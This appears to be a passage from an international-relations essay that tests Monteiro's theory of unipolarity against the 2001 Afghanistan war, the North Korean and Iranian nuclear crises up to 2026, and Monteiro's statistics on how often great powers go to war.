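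Omar told Voice of America that giving up bin Laden would mean the end of Islam in Afghanistan. He had taken the title "Commander of the Faithful" in 1996, and surrendering a Muslim guest to a non-Muslim power could have cost him the loyalty of his own fighters. In Sechser's model, a weak state worries that yielding will make the stronger state ask for more. Omar seems to have worried at least as much about how yielding would look to his followers.

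The Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, also depended on al-Qaeda in Afghanistan's civil war. The 9/11 Commission estimated that al-Qaeda gave the Taliban $10–20 million a year. It supplied fighters too, and two days before the September 11 attacks its agents assassinated Ahmad Shah Massoud, the Taliban's most capable opponent.

Omar may not have believed an invasion was coming. Abdul Salam Zaeef, the Taliban's ambassador to Pakistan, wrote years later that Omar put the chance of the Americans going beyond threats at less than 10 percent. Zaeef says he disagreed, so the account makes him look good, but it fits what Omar had seen. The United States had answered the embassy bombings with a single round of missile strikes, and it did not retaliate militarily when al-Qaeda killed 17 sailors aboard the destroyer USS Cole in October 2000.

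A week after the bombing began, a senior Taliban official offered to discuss sending bin Laden to a third country if the United States stopped the bombing and provided evidence against him. Bush refused. The Taliban may have been softening their position or may have wanted a pause before winter.

The Americans at first sent only about 100 CIA officers and a few hundred special forces soldiers, who worked with Afghan militias, chiefly the Northern Alliance, and directed air strikes on Taliban positions. Mazar-i-Sharif fell on 9 November, Kabul on 13 November and Kandahar, the Taliban's home city, on 7 December. Bin Laden escaped to Pakistan.

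### The case for calling the war defensive

Few governments disputed that the United States was acting in self-defence. The Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence the day after the attacks, although it never explicitly authorised the invasion. NATO invoked the article of its treaty that treats an attack on one member as an attack on all for the first time. The United States claimed no Afghan territory.

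For years American officials had also said the problem was the Taliban's conduct rather than their rule. Before the vote on Resolution 1333, the American representative said the Taliban would remain a threat to peace as long as they harboured terrorists (United Nations, 2000).

The Taliban government was not clearly part of the status quo either. Only Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had ever recognised it. Afghanistan's seat at the United Nations still belonged to the government that the Taliban had driven out of Kabul in 1996. The Northern Alliance was that government's army, so the United States was formally helping a recognised government recover its capital.

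### The case for calling it offensive

That government did not regain power. Its president, Burhanuddin Rabbani, returned to Kabul in November, but Afghan delegates at a conference in Bonn in December chose Hamid Karzai, whom Washington favoured, to lead a new administration. The Taliban had sheltered America's enemies, whereas the new government depended on American protection and hosted American bases. By Monteiro's definitions, a state that sets out to produce such a result is pursuing offensive dominance.

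Monteiro classifies the toppling of the Taliban under offensive dominance in his 2011 article. He is less explicit in his 2014 book, where the chapter summary leaves both Afghanistan and Kosovo unlabelled. In an outline published a year before the book, he planned case studies of the Gulf, Kosovo, Kargil and Iraq wars but not of Afghanistan. However, in the 2015 roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, he again attributed the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq to an offensive turn after September 11.

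Monteiro's theory offers one way to check the label, because he expects offensive dominance to provoke a military response in regions with rising major powers. No Middle Eastern state had the economy to mount such a response, but Afghanistan borders China and Pakistan and is close to Russia and India. Russia nevertheless shared intelligence with the United States and accepted its use of bases in Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia, China and their Central Asian partners did not ask the United States to set a date for leaving those bases until 2005.

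Russia's help does not prove that it thought American aims were defensive, because it had its own quarrel with the Taliban, who had recognised the separatist government in Chechnya. Still, the major powers nearby reacted at first as though the invasion did not threaten them, and became uneasy when the Americans stayed.

Their reaction follows the change in American aims. When the bombing began, Bush said its purpose was to disrupt al-Qaeda's bases and attack the Taliban's military capability. By December the United States was helping to choose Afghanistan's next leader. The decision to fight fits the defensive label reasonably well, while the decision to build and protect a new government fits the offensive one. Monteiro's single label fits the decision to build a government better than the decision to fight, and it affects how many years of war an analyst can attribute to defensive dominance.

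### Whether either route to war fits

The first route, in which a weak state arms and the superpower attacks to stop it, does not describe Afghanistan. The Taliban had no nuclear programme and were not about to become harder to defeat. There is also little sign that they used al-Qaeda to deter the United States, although Monteiro expects weak states without a protector to develop unconventional ways of hurting a stronger one, and a terrorist network could be one of these. The 9/11 Commission found reports that Omar opposed attacking America in 2001, and sheltering bin Laden made an invasion more likely.

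American leaders had a preventive motive because they feared a second and possibly worse attack. But they feared a group's plans, whereas the first route concerns a shift in military strength between two states.

The testing route comes closer to explaining the war. The Taliban had sheltered bin Laden for three years after his indictment with bearable consequences, and Omar misjudged how much the United States would tolerate after September 11. But in Monteiro's account, the weak state itself makes a change that it hopes is too small to fight over. Bin Laden, not the Taliban, was behind the attack, and nobody could have thought it small. The Taliban could still have handed him over, but that would not have undone the attack.

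Monteiro describes two routes to war under offensive dominance. One also begins with a weak state arming. In the other, the superpower demands changes that the weak state thinks would threaten its survival. Omar may have seen the demand to surrender bin Laden that way. But the Security Council had been making the same demand since 1999, with Russian support, so it is hard to call an American attempt to revise the international order.

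In his review of the 2011 article, Wohlforth (2012) wrote that Monteiro's logic was hard to connect to the actions of the Taliban, al-Qaeda and the Bush administration. In his view, unipolarity permitted the American interventions since 1991 but did not dictate them. Afghanistan fits this view well, since unipolarity made the invasion feasible but was not the reason for it.

Part of the reason did come from the order the United States had been defending. After the Gulf War, American forces stayed in Saudi Arabia to patrol southern Iraq. When bin Laden declared war on the United States in 1996, he made their presence in the country of Islam's holiest sites a central complaint and also blamed the United States for the deaths of Iraqi children under the sanctions. His published grievances were also propaganda, and they included American support for Israel, which long predated the Gulf War. But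 if the deployments helped him recruit, then containing Iraq contributed to a war in Afghanistan by angering people who governed no state, and neither of Monteiro's routes includes such people.

### A captured state or a sheltered group

In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Taliaferro asked whether a failed state counts as a minor power in the theory. He also asked whether a terrorist network counts as one if it finds refuge in a failed state, as al-Qaeda did, or seizes territory, as the Islamic State did in Syria and Iraq in 2014.

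Monteiro answered that his theory concerns states. Territory that a terrorist network captures can count as a recalcitrant minor power, but a network that operates inside a state without capturing it falls outside the theory. He accepted this as a limitation because such groups matter a great deal to American strategy.

The Taliban qualify under this test, but al-Qaeda does not. The Taliban, an Afghan movement, had taken Kabul in 1996 and held about 90 percent of the country by the end of 2000. They collected taxes, ran courts and fought a conventional war against the Northern Alliance. Al-Qaeda was a mostly foreign organisation that relied on them for land and safety. Its money and fighters gave it influence over Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader, but he could still have expelled it, and the clerics who met in Kabul assumed he could.

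The theory covers the confrontation between the United States and the Taliban government but not the attack that caused it. The attack also contradicts the theory's assumption that a government chooses how far to provoke the superpower, because Osama bin Laden, Mullah Omar's guest, made that choice for him. The United States had few al-Qaeda targets to threaten, so it threatened the government that sheltered the group. The Taliban refused to hand over bin Laden because they valued him, doubted the threat, or both.

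### Pakistan, and an earlier superpower

The Taliban had a patron in Pakistan, which had supplied them with money, fuel and advisers. In the UN Security Council's debate on Resolution 1333, one speaker denounced a "Pakistan/Taliban/bin Laden alliance". Pakistan's nuclear weapons made it a major power in Monteiro's classification.

Within days of the September attacks, Pakistan's ruler, Pervez Musharraf, agreed to let American forces use its airspace and some of its bases. He told Pakistanis that a wrong decision could endanger the country's nuclear weapons and its cause in Kashmir. Russia and China did not help the Taliban either. According to an essay printed in the Congressional Record (2001), the two had often flirted with an alliance against American dominance, but each had more to gain from good relations with Washington. This supports Monteiro's view that major powers will not risk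 much for a state that defies the superpower.

Wohlforth proposed testing how much protectors matter by comparing similar cases from periods with different numbers of great powers. The Soviet and American wars in Afghanistan allow a rough comparison. When the Soviet Union invaded in 1979, the United States armed the Afghan resistance through Pakistan, eventually with anti-aircraft missiles. About 15,000 Soviet soldiers died in nine years. After invading in 2001, the United States lost about 2,460 service members in almost twenty years, and no great power armed its opponents on a similar scale.

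The Soviet and American armies differed in many other ways, including tactics and medical care, so the lack of a sponsor explains only part of the gap in losses. The comparison still favours Monteiro's argument that a superpower suffers lower losses in war when it has no rival. Lower losses may also have helped the Americans stay twice as long as the Soviets.

But Pakistan changed sides only in part. After 2001 it let Taliban leaders live, recruit and plan on its territory. The United States sent drones and occasional raids across the border but would not invade a nuclear-armed country whose roads it needed to supply its own troops. Monteiro finds that major powers lack the ability to fight far from home to protect a client, but Pakistan did not need that ability because its client was next door.

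### From two months to twenty years

In December 2001, as Kandahar was about to fall, Taliban leaders discussed surrender terms with Karzai. The American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, ruled out any deal that would let Omar live freely, and the Taliban were not represented at the Bonn conference. International peacekeepers operated only in Kabul until late 2003, then expanded across the country. By 2006 the Taliban were waging a large insurgency, and by 2010 about 100,000 American troops were in Afghanistan. American commandos killed bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011, and the war continued for another ten years.

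E-International Relations' *Beyond Good and Evil* blames officials in the field for reacting to events and taking on more and more commitments without a coherent plan. It argues that the United States might have avoided the insurgency by reconciling with the Taliban and accepting an illiberal Afghan government. Adam Wunische's book *Unwinnable Wars*, reviewed by Air University, is more pessimistic. It argues that so many factors worked against armed state-building in Afghanistan that policymakers should have asked whether to attempt it at all.

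In *Out of Afghanistan*, Latham explains why the mission seemed sensible at the time. He describes it as a product of primacy, a strategy of using American power to "uphold, police and defend" a liberal international order. Monteiro classifies primacy as offensive. Both descriptions can be accurate because Afghanistan had never belonged to that order. Officials who believed they were defending the order first had to extend it to Afghanistan and then defend it there.

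Protecting the new Afghan government cost much more than overthrowing the Taliban. The Defense Department spent more than $800 billion on the war, and the United States spent about $145 billion more on reconstruction. At least 66,000 Afghan soldiers and police died, along with more than 46,000 civilians. Wohlforth attributed well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990 to the counterinsurgencies in Afghanistan and Iraq, and asked how a theory about relations between states could explain them. Monteiro recommends defensive dominance on condition that wars against weak states stay cheap, which in Afghanistan was true only of the initial war against the Taliban government.

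In February 2020 the United States agreed to withdraw its troops, and the Taliban promised not to let al-Qaeda use Afghan soil to threaten the United States. The Taliban retook Kabul on 15 August 2021, and the last American troops left on 30 August. Latham argued that this was not a strategic disaster, because Russia, China and Iran would have to cope with a dangerous neighbour. Russia has coped better than he expected, and recognised the Taliban government in July 2025. If he was right that the United States could lose Afghanistan without serious strategic harm, it had spent most of twenty years fighting for a minor strategic interest.

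The Taliban did not keep their promise for long. In July 2022 an American drone killed bin Laden's successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, at a house in central Kabul. The United States still could not make the Taliban stop sheltering al-Qaeda's leaders, but this time it did not try to overthrow the government.

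## Nuclear programmes in North Korea and Iran, 1990 to 2026

North Korea and Iran are better tests of Monteiro's arming route than the wars in Kuwait, Kosovo and Afghanistan, none of which began because a weak state was building nuclear weapons. In 2011 Monteiro described both countries as recalcitrant minor powers that were developing a nuclear capability because they had no great-power sponsor and could not be sure of American intentions. The United States bombed Iran, which has no known warhead, in June 2025 and went to war with it in February 2026. It has not attacked North Korea, which has dozens of warheads.

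### The strike that Clinton considered

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which builds up in a reactor's fuel, or uranium enriched until it is mostly the isotope uranium-235. North Korea began with plutonium. Its reactor at Yongbyon started up in 1986, when the country was still a Soviet ally, so North Korea was probably interested in a bomb before it lost Soviet protection.

In September 1990 Moscow told North Korea that it would recognise South Korea. According to *The Two Koreas*, a history by the journalist Don Oberdorfer, North Korea's foreign minister replied that his country would then have to supply itself with the weapons for which it had relied on its alliance with Moscow. His reply is close to the reasoning Monteiro attributes to a state in extreme self-help, although it was also a threat that he hoped would change Moscow's mind.

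In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. The government refused to open two suspected waste sites. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. It suspended its withdrawal in order to negotiate, but in May 1994 it began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from a reactor, which contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs.

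The Pentagon prepared a plan to destroy Yongbyon from the air. The defence secretary, William Perry, expected the strike to work but also to start a war. American commanders estimated that the first 90 days of fighting would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops, not counting civilians. Perry therefore preferred to begin with sanctions and reinforcements, though North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. On 16 June President Bill Clinton and his advisers were discussing how many more troops to send when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, had agreed to freeze the programme.

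Until that call, the crisis had followed the arming route closely. A weak state that had lost its main protector was moving towards a bomb, the superpower had demanded that it stop, and both were preparing for war.

### The Agreed Framework and its collapse

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea shut the Yongbyon reactor under inspection and stopped building two larger ones. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year, two modern reactors less suited to making bomb material, and steps towards normal relations. They arranged the exchange in stages so that neither had to rely much on the other's word. This eased the commitment problem, and the reactor stayed shut for eight years.

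North Korea continued its nuclear work in secret, buying enrichment technology in the late 1990s from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Debs and Monteiro's theory would predict this, because inspectors could tell whether a reactor was running much more easily than they could find centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Americans were also slow to deliver. They had aimed to finish the first modern reactor by 2003, but workers only began pouring its concrete in August 2002.

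That October, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and extracted the plutonium from the stored fuel rods. It tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006.

Monteiro attributes the timing to American strategy, arguing that North Korea avoided crossing the nuclear threshold as long as the United States defended the status quo, then "wasted little time" once Washington went on the offensive in late 2001. Two weeks after Baghdad fell in April 2003, North Korean officials told the Americans that their country had nuclear weapons. But the change in strategy explains why North Korea stopped hiding its programme better than it explains why the programme existed, because North Korea had gone to Khan's network years earlier.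 It had also left the treaty two months before the invasion of Iraq.

### Why the United States did not attack

Seoul lies about 50 kilometres from the border, within range of North Korean artillery, and about half of South Korea's people live in or around it. In the preventive-war calculation, waiting is the better choice if the expected losses from fighting are high enough, and Seoul's exposure made them that high. South Korea, the ally that the United States was protecting, had the most to lose from a war, and its president in 1994, Kim Young-sam, later said that he had told Clinton he opposed a strike.

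This case does not fit Monteiro's ranking of states well. He defines a major power as one with a reasonable chance of avoiding defeat by the superpower. North Korea had little chance of that in 1994, so it would have been a minor power, which by definition cannot deter the superpower. Yet its conventional weapons seem to have deterred the United States, because even a war that the United States won would have done too much harm.

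North Korea also had some protection from China. Their 1961 treaty, which commits each to defend the other, remained in force, and China had fought the United States in Korea in 1950. Monteiro's doubts about whether major powers can defend distant clients apply less to North Korea, because it borders China.

The invasion of Iraq also helped North Korea, which extracted plutonium in 2003 while the American army was engaged in the Gulf. This fits Monteiro's expectation that a war against one defiant state gives others a chance to arm.

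North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and in 2017 it tested missiles that could probably reach the American mainland. President Donald Trump threatened North Korea that year, then met its leader, Kim Jong Un, three times in 2018 and 2019 but did not get him to disarm. In 2022 North Korea passed a law declaring its nuclear status irreversible. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had assembled about 50 warheads and had enough material for up to 40 more. North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia in 2024 and sent troops to fight Ukraine. It is no longer in extreme self-help, because it can deter an attack and has at least one nuclear-armed ally.

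### Iran's programme and the 2015 agreement

Iran's nuclear programme began in the 1950s under the shah, a monarch allied with the United States. Monteiro writes that it gained new momentum around the end of the Cold War for three reasons. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, who favoured it, succeeded Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, who had not. The 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Above all, the United States enlarged its military presence in the region after that war.

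The order of events makes it doubtful that the last reason was the main one. Iran obtained centrifuge designs from Khan's network in 1987, during its war with Iraq, when there were still two superpowers. It had lacked a great-power protector since its 1979 revolution, so it had none to lose in 1991. Iran's leaders already had a reason to start a nuclear programme because Iraq had chemical weapons and nuclear ambitions. The large American force that later arrived next door may have given them a stronger reason to continue.

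In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Monteiro argues that the invasion of Iraq then led Iran to speed up its nuclear programme. The evidence for this is mixed. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its work on weapon design in the autumn of 2003, a few months after the invasion. But Iran continued to develop enrichment, which has civilian uses and which it has always called peaceful. Fear of attack may have encouraged Iran to keep the ability to build a bomb while avoiding the steps most likely to provoke an attack.

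From 2006 the Security Council, with Russia and China voting in favour, demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium. Iran instead expanded from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000, and in 2010 it began enriching to 20 percent. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3–5 percent, and weapons about 90 percent. Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes much more than half the work needed to reach weapons grade.

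In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States and five other powers. It agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and stockpile no more than about 200 kilograms of it. It also agreed to cut its centrifuges by about two-thirds and let inspectors monitor its whole nuclear supply chain. In return, the other powers lifted sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

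In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Monteiro attributed the nuclear agreement with Iran to an explicit American threat of force, though sanctions relief was at least as visible a part of the bargain. The agreement let inspectors see whether Iran was arming and gave the United States time to respond. Monteiro's work with Debs suggests that these two features would prevent a war, but the agreement could not bind the next American president.

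### From the American withdrawal to the strikes of June 2025

Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then exceeded them in steps. It returned to 20 percent enrichment in January 2021 and reached 60 percent that April, after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. It also stopped applying the additional rules that let inspectors visit undeclared sites.

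The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the agency's board, estimates that Iran had about 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium by 13 June 2025, nearly 50 times the limit in the 2015 agreement. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In March 2025, American intelligence agencies had said they did not believe Iran was building a weapon.

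Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, a day after the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations and two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. The United States joined on 22 June by bombing nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later. On 12 June, Iran had told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes Iran's other declared enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged, but nobody outside Iran knows the condition of this one.

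The bombing damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged that the stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent had probably survived. Iranian officials said the damage had stopped enrichment. That November, the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the sites that were not bombed, but that Iran had kept them away from the most important ones. Iran ended an agreement on restoring inspections the same month, after the agency's board demanded more information.

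### The war that began in February 2026

American and Iranian officials held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with the head of the IAEA attending as an adviser. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The first strikes killed Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and it closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil leaves the Gulf.

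A ceasefire began on 8 April, and in mid-June the two governments signed a memorandum on ending the war. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), the draft required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and the United States to waive sanctions but not end them permanently. A president could restore the sanctions in a day, while Iran would need time and working centrifuges to enrich the diluted uranium again. Iran had good reason to consider this difference, because the United States had left the earlier nuclear deal and restored sanctions in 2018.

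Negotiators had 60 days to turn the memorandum into a final agreement but missed the 17 August deadline. By then the ceasefire had collapsed over Iranian attacks on shipping in July. The United States carried out further strikes in September. In early December, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, and that the United States was blockading Iranian ports.

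Neither government seems eager to compromise. Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran did not trust the United States and wanted it either to meet seven demands or to take steps to build confidence.

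The 2026 attacks damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz and severely damaged a heavy water plant at Khondab, judging by satellite images the IAEA examined. Their effect on the uranium is unknown. By June 2026 inspectors had regained access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, and the agency could not give the size, composition or location of the uranium stockpile. In November it again reported regular vehicle traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where it believes Iran stored its most highly enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association thinks the agency is probably worried that Iran is moving some of this uranium towards the uninspected enrichment plant. Iran has also raised the prospect of 90 percent enrichment, Stephen N R reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*.

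### How well Monteiro's forecast did

In 2011 Monteiro wrote that Iran would probably go on pursuing a nuclear capability and that the United States was likely to oppose it and, "if necessary, resort to the use of force". Both happened. The forecast deserves credit, especially compared with the view that a world with one superpower would be peaceful. But it gave no date, and because it included the words "if necessary", it would not have been wrong if the 2015 agreement had lasted. At the time, many people who did not share Monteiro's theory also expected a strike on Iran.

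The theory is better at explaining why nobody stopped the Americans. Russia and China condemned the attack in 2026 but did not fight for Iran. Russia's partnership treaty with Iran, signed in January 2025, contained no promise of mutual defence. As with Serbia in 1999, support from a nuclear-armed power did not make an attack on its partner too dangerous.

Monteiro's argument is less able to explain why the attack came in 2025. Israel fired first and may have forced the American decision. Monteiro mentioned in a footnote that Israel might act, but his argument concerns the superpower. The losses an attacker could expect had also fallen during 2024, although the number of great powers had not changed. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed partly to deter such an attack, and had destroyed much of Iran's air defence.

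Debs and Monteiro expected wars over programmes that a superpower cannot see, but Iran's enrichment was fairly visible before the June 2025 strikes, and inspectors were still measuring its output. Iran seems to have thought it could approach a weapon in small steps, each too small to start a war, and use each step to bargain for sanctions relief. This strategy resembles Monteiro's testing route as much as his arming route. The strikes then made the programme much harder to see, which by Debs and Monteiro's reasoning increases the danger of another preventive war.

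Iran's decades-old threat to close the Strait of Hormuz was its equivalent of North Korea's threat to shell Seoul. It failed to deter the attack, perhaps because American leaders doubted that Iran could keep the strait closed. Clinton might have chosen differently in 1994 if North Korea's guns had been as easy to discount. Closing the strait has been more effective than threatening to close it. The Pentagon put the military cost of the war at $48.3 billion by November 2026, and Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for the Republican defeat in that month's elections. The Arms Control Association thinks opposition in both parties now makes escalation unlikely.

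### Preserving the balance of power or replacing a government

Using force against Iran counts as defensive dominance only if the purpose was to preserve the existing distribution of power, but American aims shifted several times.

| Date | What the United States did | What it wanted | Closest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Exchanged sanctions relief for limits on enrichment | An Iran without a bomb, under the same government | Defensive |
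| 2018 | Left the agreement and restored sanctions | A stricter nuclear deal, and an Iran that stopped arming its allies and left Syria | Partly offensive |
| June 2025 | Bombed three nuclear sites | An Iran without a bomb | Mostly defensive |
| February 2026 | Attacked nationwide with Israel and helped kill the supreme leader | A new government, as well as an end to the nuclear and missile programmes | Offensive |
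| April to December 2026 | Negotiated, blockaded ports and carried out further strikes | Control of the uranium and an open strait, with an occasional call for revolt | Mixed |

The June 2025 strikes on Iran come closest to the arming route under a defensive aim, but whether the aim was defensive depends on which status quo is the baseline. Iran had possessed enrichment plants for two decades, so destroying them changed the existing balance of power. The strikes were defensive if the status quo to be preserved was one in which Iran had no quick path to a bomb. At the time, Trump also publicly raised the possibility of a change of government, while Vance denied that this was the goal.

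In February 2026 Trump told Iranians to take over their government once the bombing ended. Secretary of State Marco Rubio later said the objectives had nothing to do with Iran's leaders, and in June Trump said he had never cared about changing the regime. In September he again urged Iranians to rise up. No uprising had occurred by the time of the denials, so Trump's February statement is better evidence of what he hoped for when he chose to fight. By Monteiro's definitions, a war fought in the hope of changing a regime belongs to a strategy of offensive dominance.

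Still, the defensive aim may help explain the offensive one. Bombing can destroy centrifuges, but a government that wants them can build more, and it can't convincingly promise not to. Eight months after the first strikes, Washington faced the same government and the same uranium, with fewer inspectors. A superpower in that position can bomb again every few years, accept the risk or try to install a government it trusts. Trying to preserve the distribution of power can therefore lead it to try to change a state's alignment, which makes Monteiro's two kinds of dominance hard to distinguish.

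### Programmes that began before 1991

Beckley objected that no state had started a new nuclear weapons programme since 1991. Monteiro replied, in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, that Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea already had one. The histories of North Korea and Iran support Monteiro on the dates. They also support Beckley on the causes, since both governments began their programmes under bipolarity and Iran did so largely because of a neighbour.

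The number of states that built a bomb is a poor measure of how many governments wanted one, because a state without a protector is easier to stop. A better test is what governments did with their programmes after the Soviet Union collapsed. North Korea went from a single reactor to an arsenal, and Iran from designs on paper to thousands of centrifuges. But inspections ended Iraq's programme in the 1990s, and Libya gave up its own.

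Syria may be an exception to Beckley's claim. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA later judged was very likely a nuclear reactor. American officials said North Korea had helped build it and that construction had started around 2001. Syria had lost its Soviet patron and was on poor terms with Washington, as Monteiro would expect. It was also a neighbour and enemy of Israel, as Beckley would expect, and Israel attacked after the United States declined to.

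### What other weak states could learn

Unlike North Korea, Libya gave up its nuclear programme. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had bought centrifuges from Khan's network. He opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, as they prepared to invade Iraq, and renounced the programme that December. Monteiro credits the implicit threat of attack, though Gaddafi had been seeking relief from sanctions since the 1990s, and the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts in October 2003 had exposed him. The United States restored relations and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

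In 2011 NATO aircraft intervened in a Libyan uprising, and rebels killed Gaddafi that October. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to invade. Khamenei made a similar point by contrasting Libya with Iran. Both were defending choices they had already made, so their statements are weak evidence that Libya changed their minds. Libya had also been years away from a working bomb, and the intervention began with a revolt that nobody foresaw in 2003. But a government deciding whether to disarm has to consider unforeseen events, and the United States had shown that its assurances might not hold when they happen.

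Iran stopped short of building a bomb for two decades, which neither satisfied its enemies nor deterred them. Another government could conclude that it should build a bomb quickly or not start. It could also conclude that admitting inspectors is dangerous. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that normal inspections had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" after attacks on sites it had declared. If other states adopt that view, superpowers will have to guess more often about what those states are building.

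Having no nuclear programme does not guarantee safety either. Venezuela had none, and in January 2026 American forces captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. So far few governments seem to have responded to these cases by starting a programme, and for most governments good relations with Washington remain an easier form of protection. But it is too early to know what governments learned from the attacks of 2025 and 2026, because a secret programme would take years to be discovered.

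## What the count of American wars shows

Case studies can show how wars begin between a sole superpower and weak states, but not whether such wars are more common than they would be with two or more great powers. In 2011, Monteiro offered statistics on that question, comparing three periods: 1816 to 1945, when there were several great powers (multipolarity); the Cold War, when there were two (bipolarity); and 1990 to 2011, when there was one.

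His unit is the great-power year, meaning one great power existing for one calendar year. Eight states were great powers for at least part of the first period, ranging from 48 years for the United States to all 130 for Britain. Together they account for 791 great-power years. The two Cold War superpowers account for 88, and the United States accounts for 22 after 1989.

| | Multipolarity, 1816–1945 | Bipolarity, 1946–1989 | Unipolarity, 1990–2011 |
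|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| New wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| New wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |

By these two measures, Monteiro called unipolarity "the most conflict prone of all the systems". He added that the first two decades of unipolarity made up less than 10 percent of United States history but more than 25 percent of its time at war. His arithmetic is correct, but the 59 percent combines two strategies and two kinds of war.

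### War years under each strategy

The 13 war years are 1991, 1999 and every year from 2001 to 2011. Monteiro says the United States turned to offensive dominance in late 2001, and he attributes the wars fought in 11 of those 13 years to that strategy. From 1990 to 2000, when he says the United States mostly defended the status quo, it was at war in two of 11 years, or 18 percent. That is the same share as under multipolarity and slightly more than during the Cold War.

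The years from 2006 to 2011 are harder to classify. The 2011 article ends the offensive period in 2005, but Monteiro wrote in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues that the United States returned to defensive dominance after a decade of fighting in the region. If these six years count as defensive, the defensive total rises to eight war years in 17, or 47 percent. But the United States spent them fighting wars it had started under the offensive strategy. It makes more sense to attribute a war to the strategy under which it began, and on that basis the figures give little sign that a superpower fights unusually often when it only defends the status quo.

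### Wars per great power and wars per year

Monteiro describes the last row of the table as the probability that a war involving a great power would break out "in any given year". That is true only of the last period, when there was one great power. Before 1946, several great powers existed at once, and each adds its own years to the total he divides by. Dividing by calendar years instead ranks the periods differently.

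| Period | New wars | Calendar years | New wars per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipolarity | 33 | 130 | 0.25 |
| Bipolarity | 3 | 44 | 0.07 |
| Unipolarity | 4 | 22 | 0.18 |

By this measure, a war involving a great power began about every four years under multipolarity, every 15 years during the Cold War and every five and a half years under unipolarity. The calendar rate better shows how often such wars begin. A rate per great power better shows how warlike each one is, but Monteiro's version understates this for the multipolar period. He counts the First World War as one war, although all eight great powers fought in it and all eight add to the years by which he divides.

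The gap between unipolarity and the Cold War also depends on very few events. Seven wars began between 1946 and 2011, four of them in the last 22 years. If wars broke out at random and at a constant rate, at least four of the seven would fall in that final third of the period about one time in six, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Errors in the underlying data matter more when there are so few wars. Removing one war from the unipolar period would cut its rate by a quarter. Monteiro took his list from the Correlates of War project, an academic database of wars since 1816. In *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, Stam, Reiter and Horowitz (2014) applied the project's own rules to its 95 wars between states and found that more than 30 percent needed a correction to at least one key entry, such as who took part or whether the war belonged on the list.

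### When the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq ended

Monteiro presents his figures as a count of interstate wars, meaning wars between recognised states. The Correlates of War (COW) project counts a conflict as a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths within 12 months, and it classifies each war by who does most of the killing on each side. As Sarkees explains in *The COW Typology of War*, a war changes category when one of the main combatants changes.

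By these rules, the interstate war in Afghanistan lasted from 7 October to 22 December 2001, and the one in Iraq from 19 March to 2 May 2003. The project classifies the fighting after the Taliban and Iraqi governments fell as "extra-state" war, between a state and an armed group outside its borders. Counting only interstate wars, the United States was at war in four of the 22 years (1991, 1999, 2001 and 2003), or 18 percent of them rather than 59 percent.

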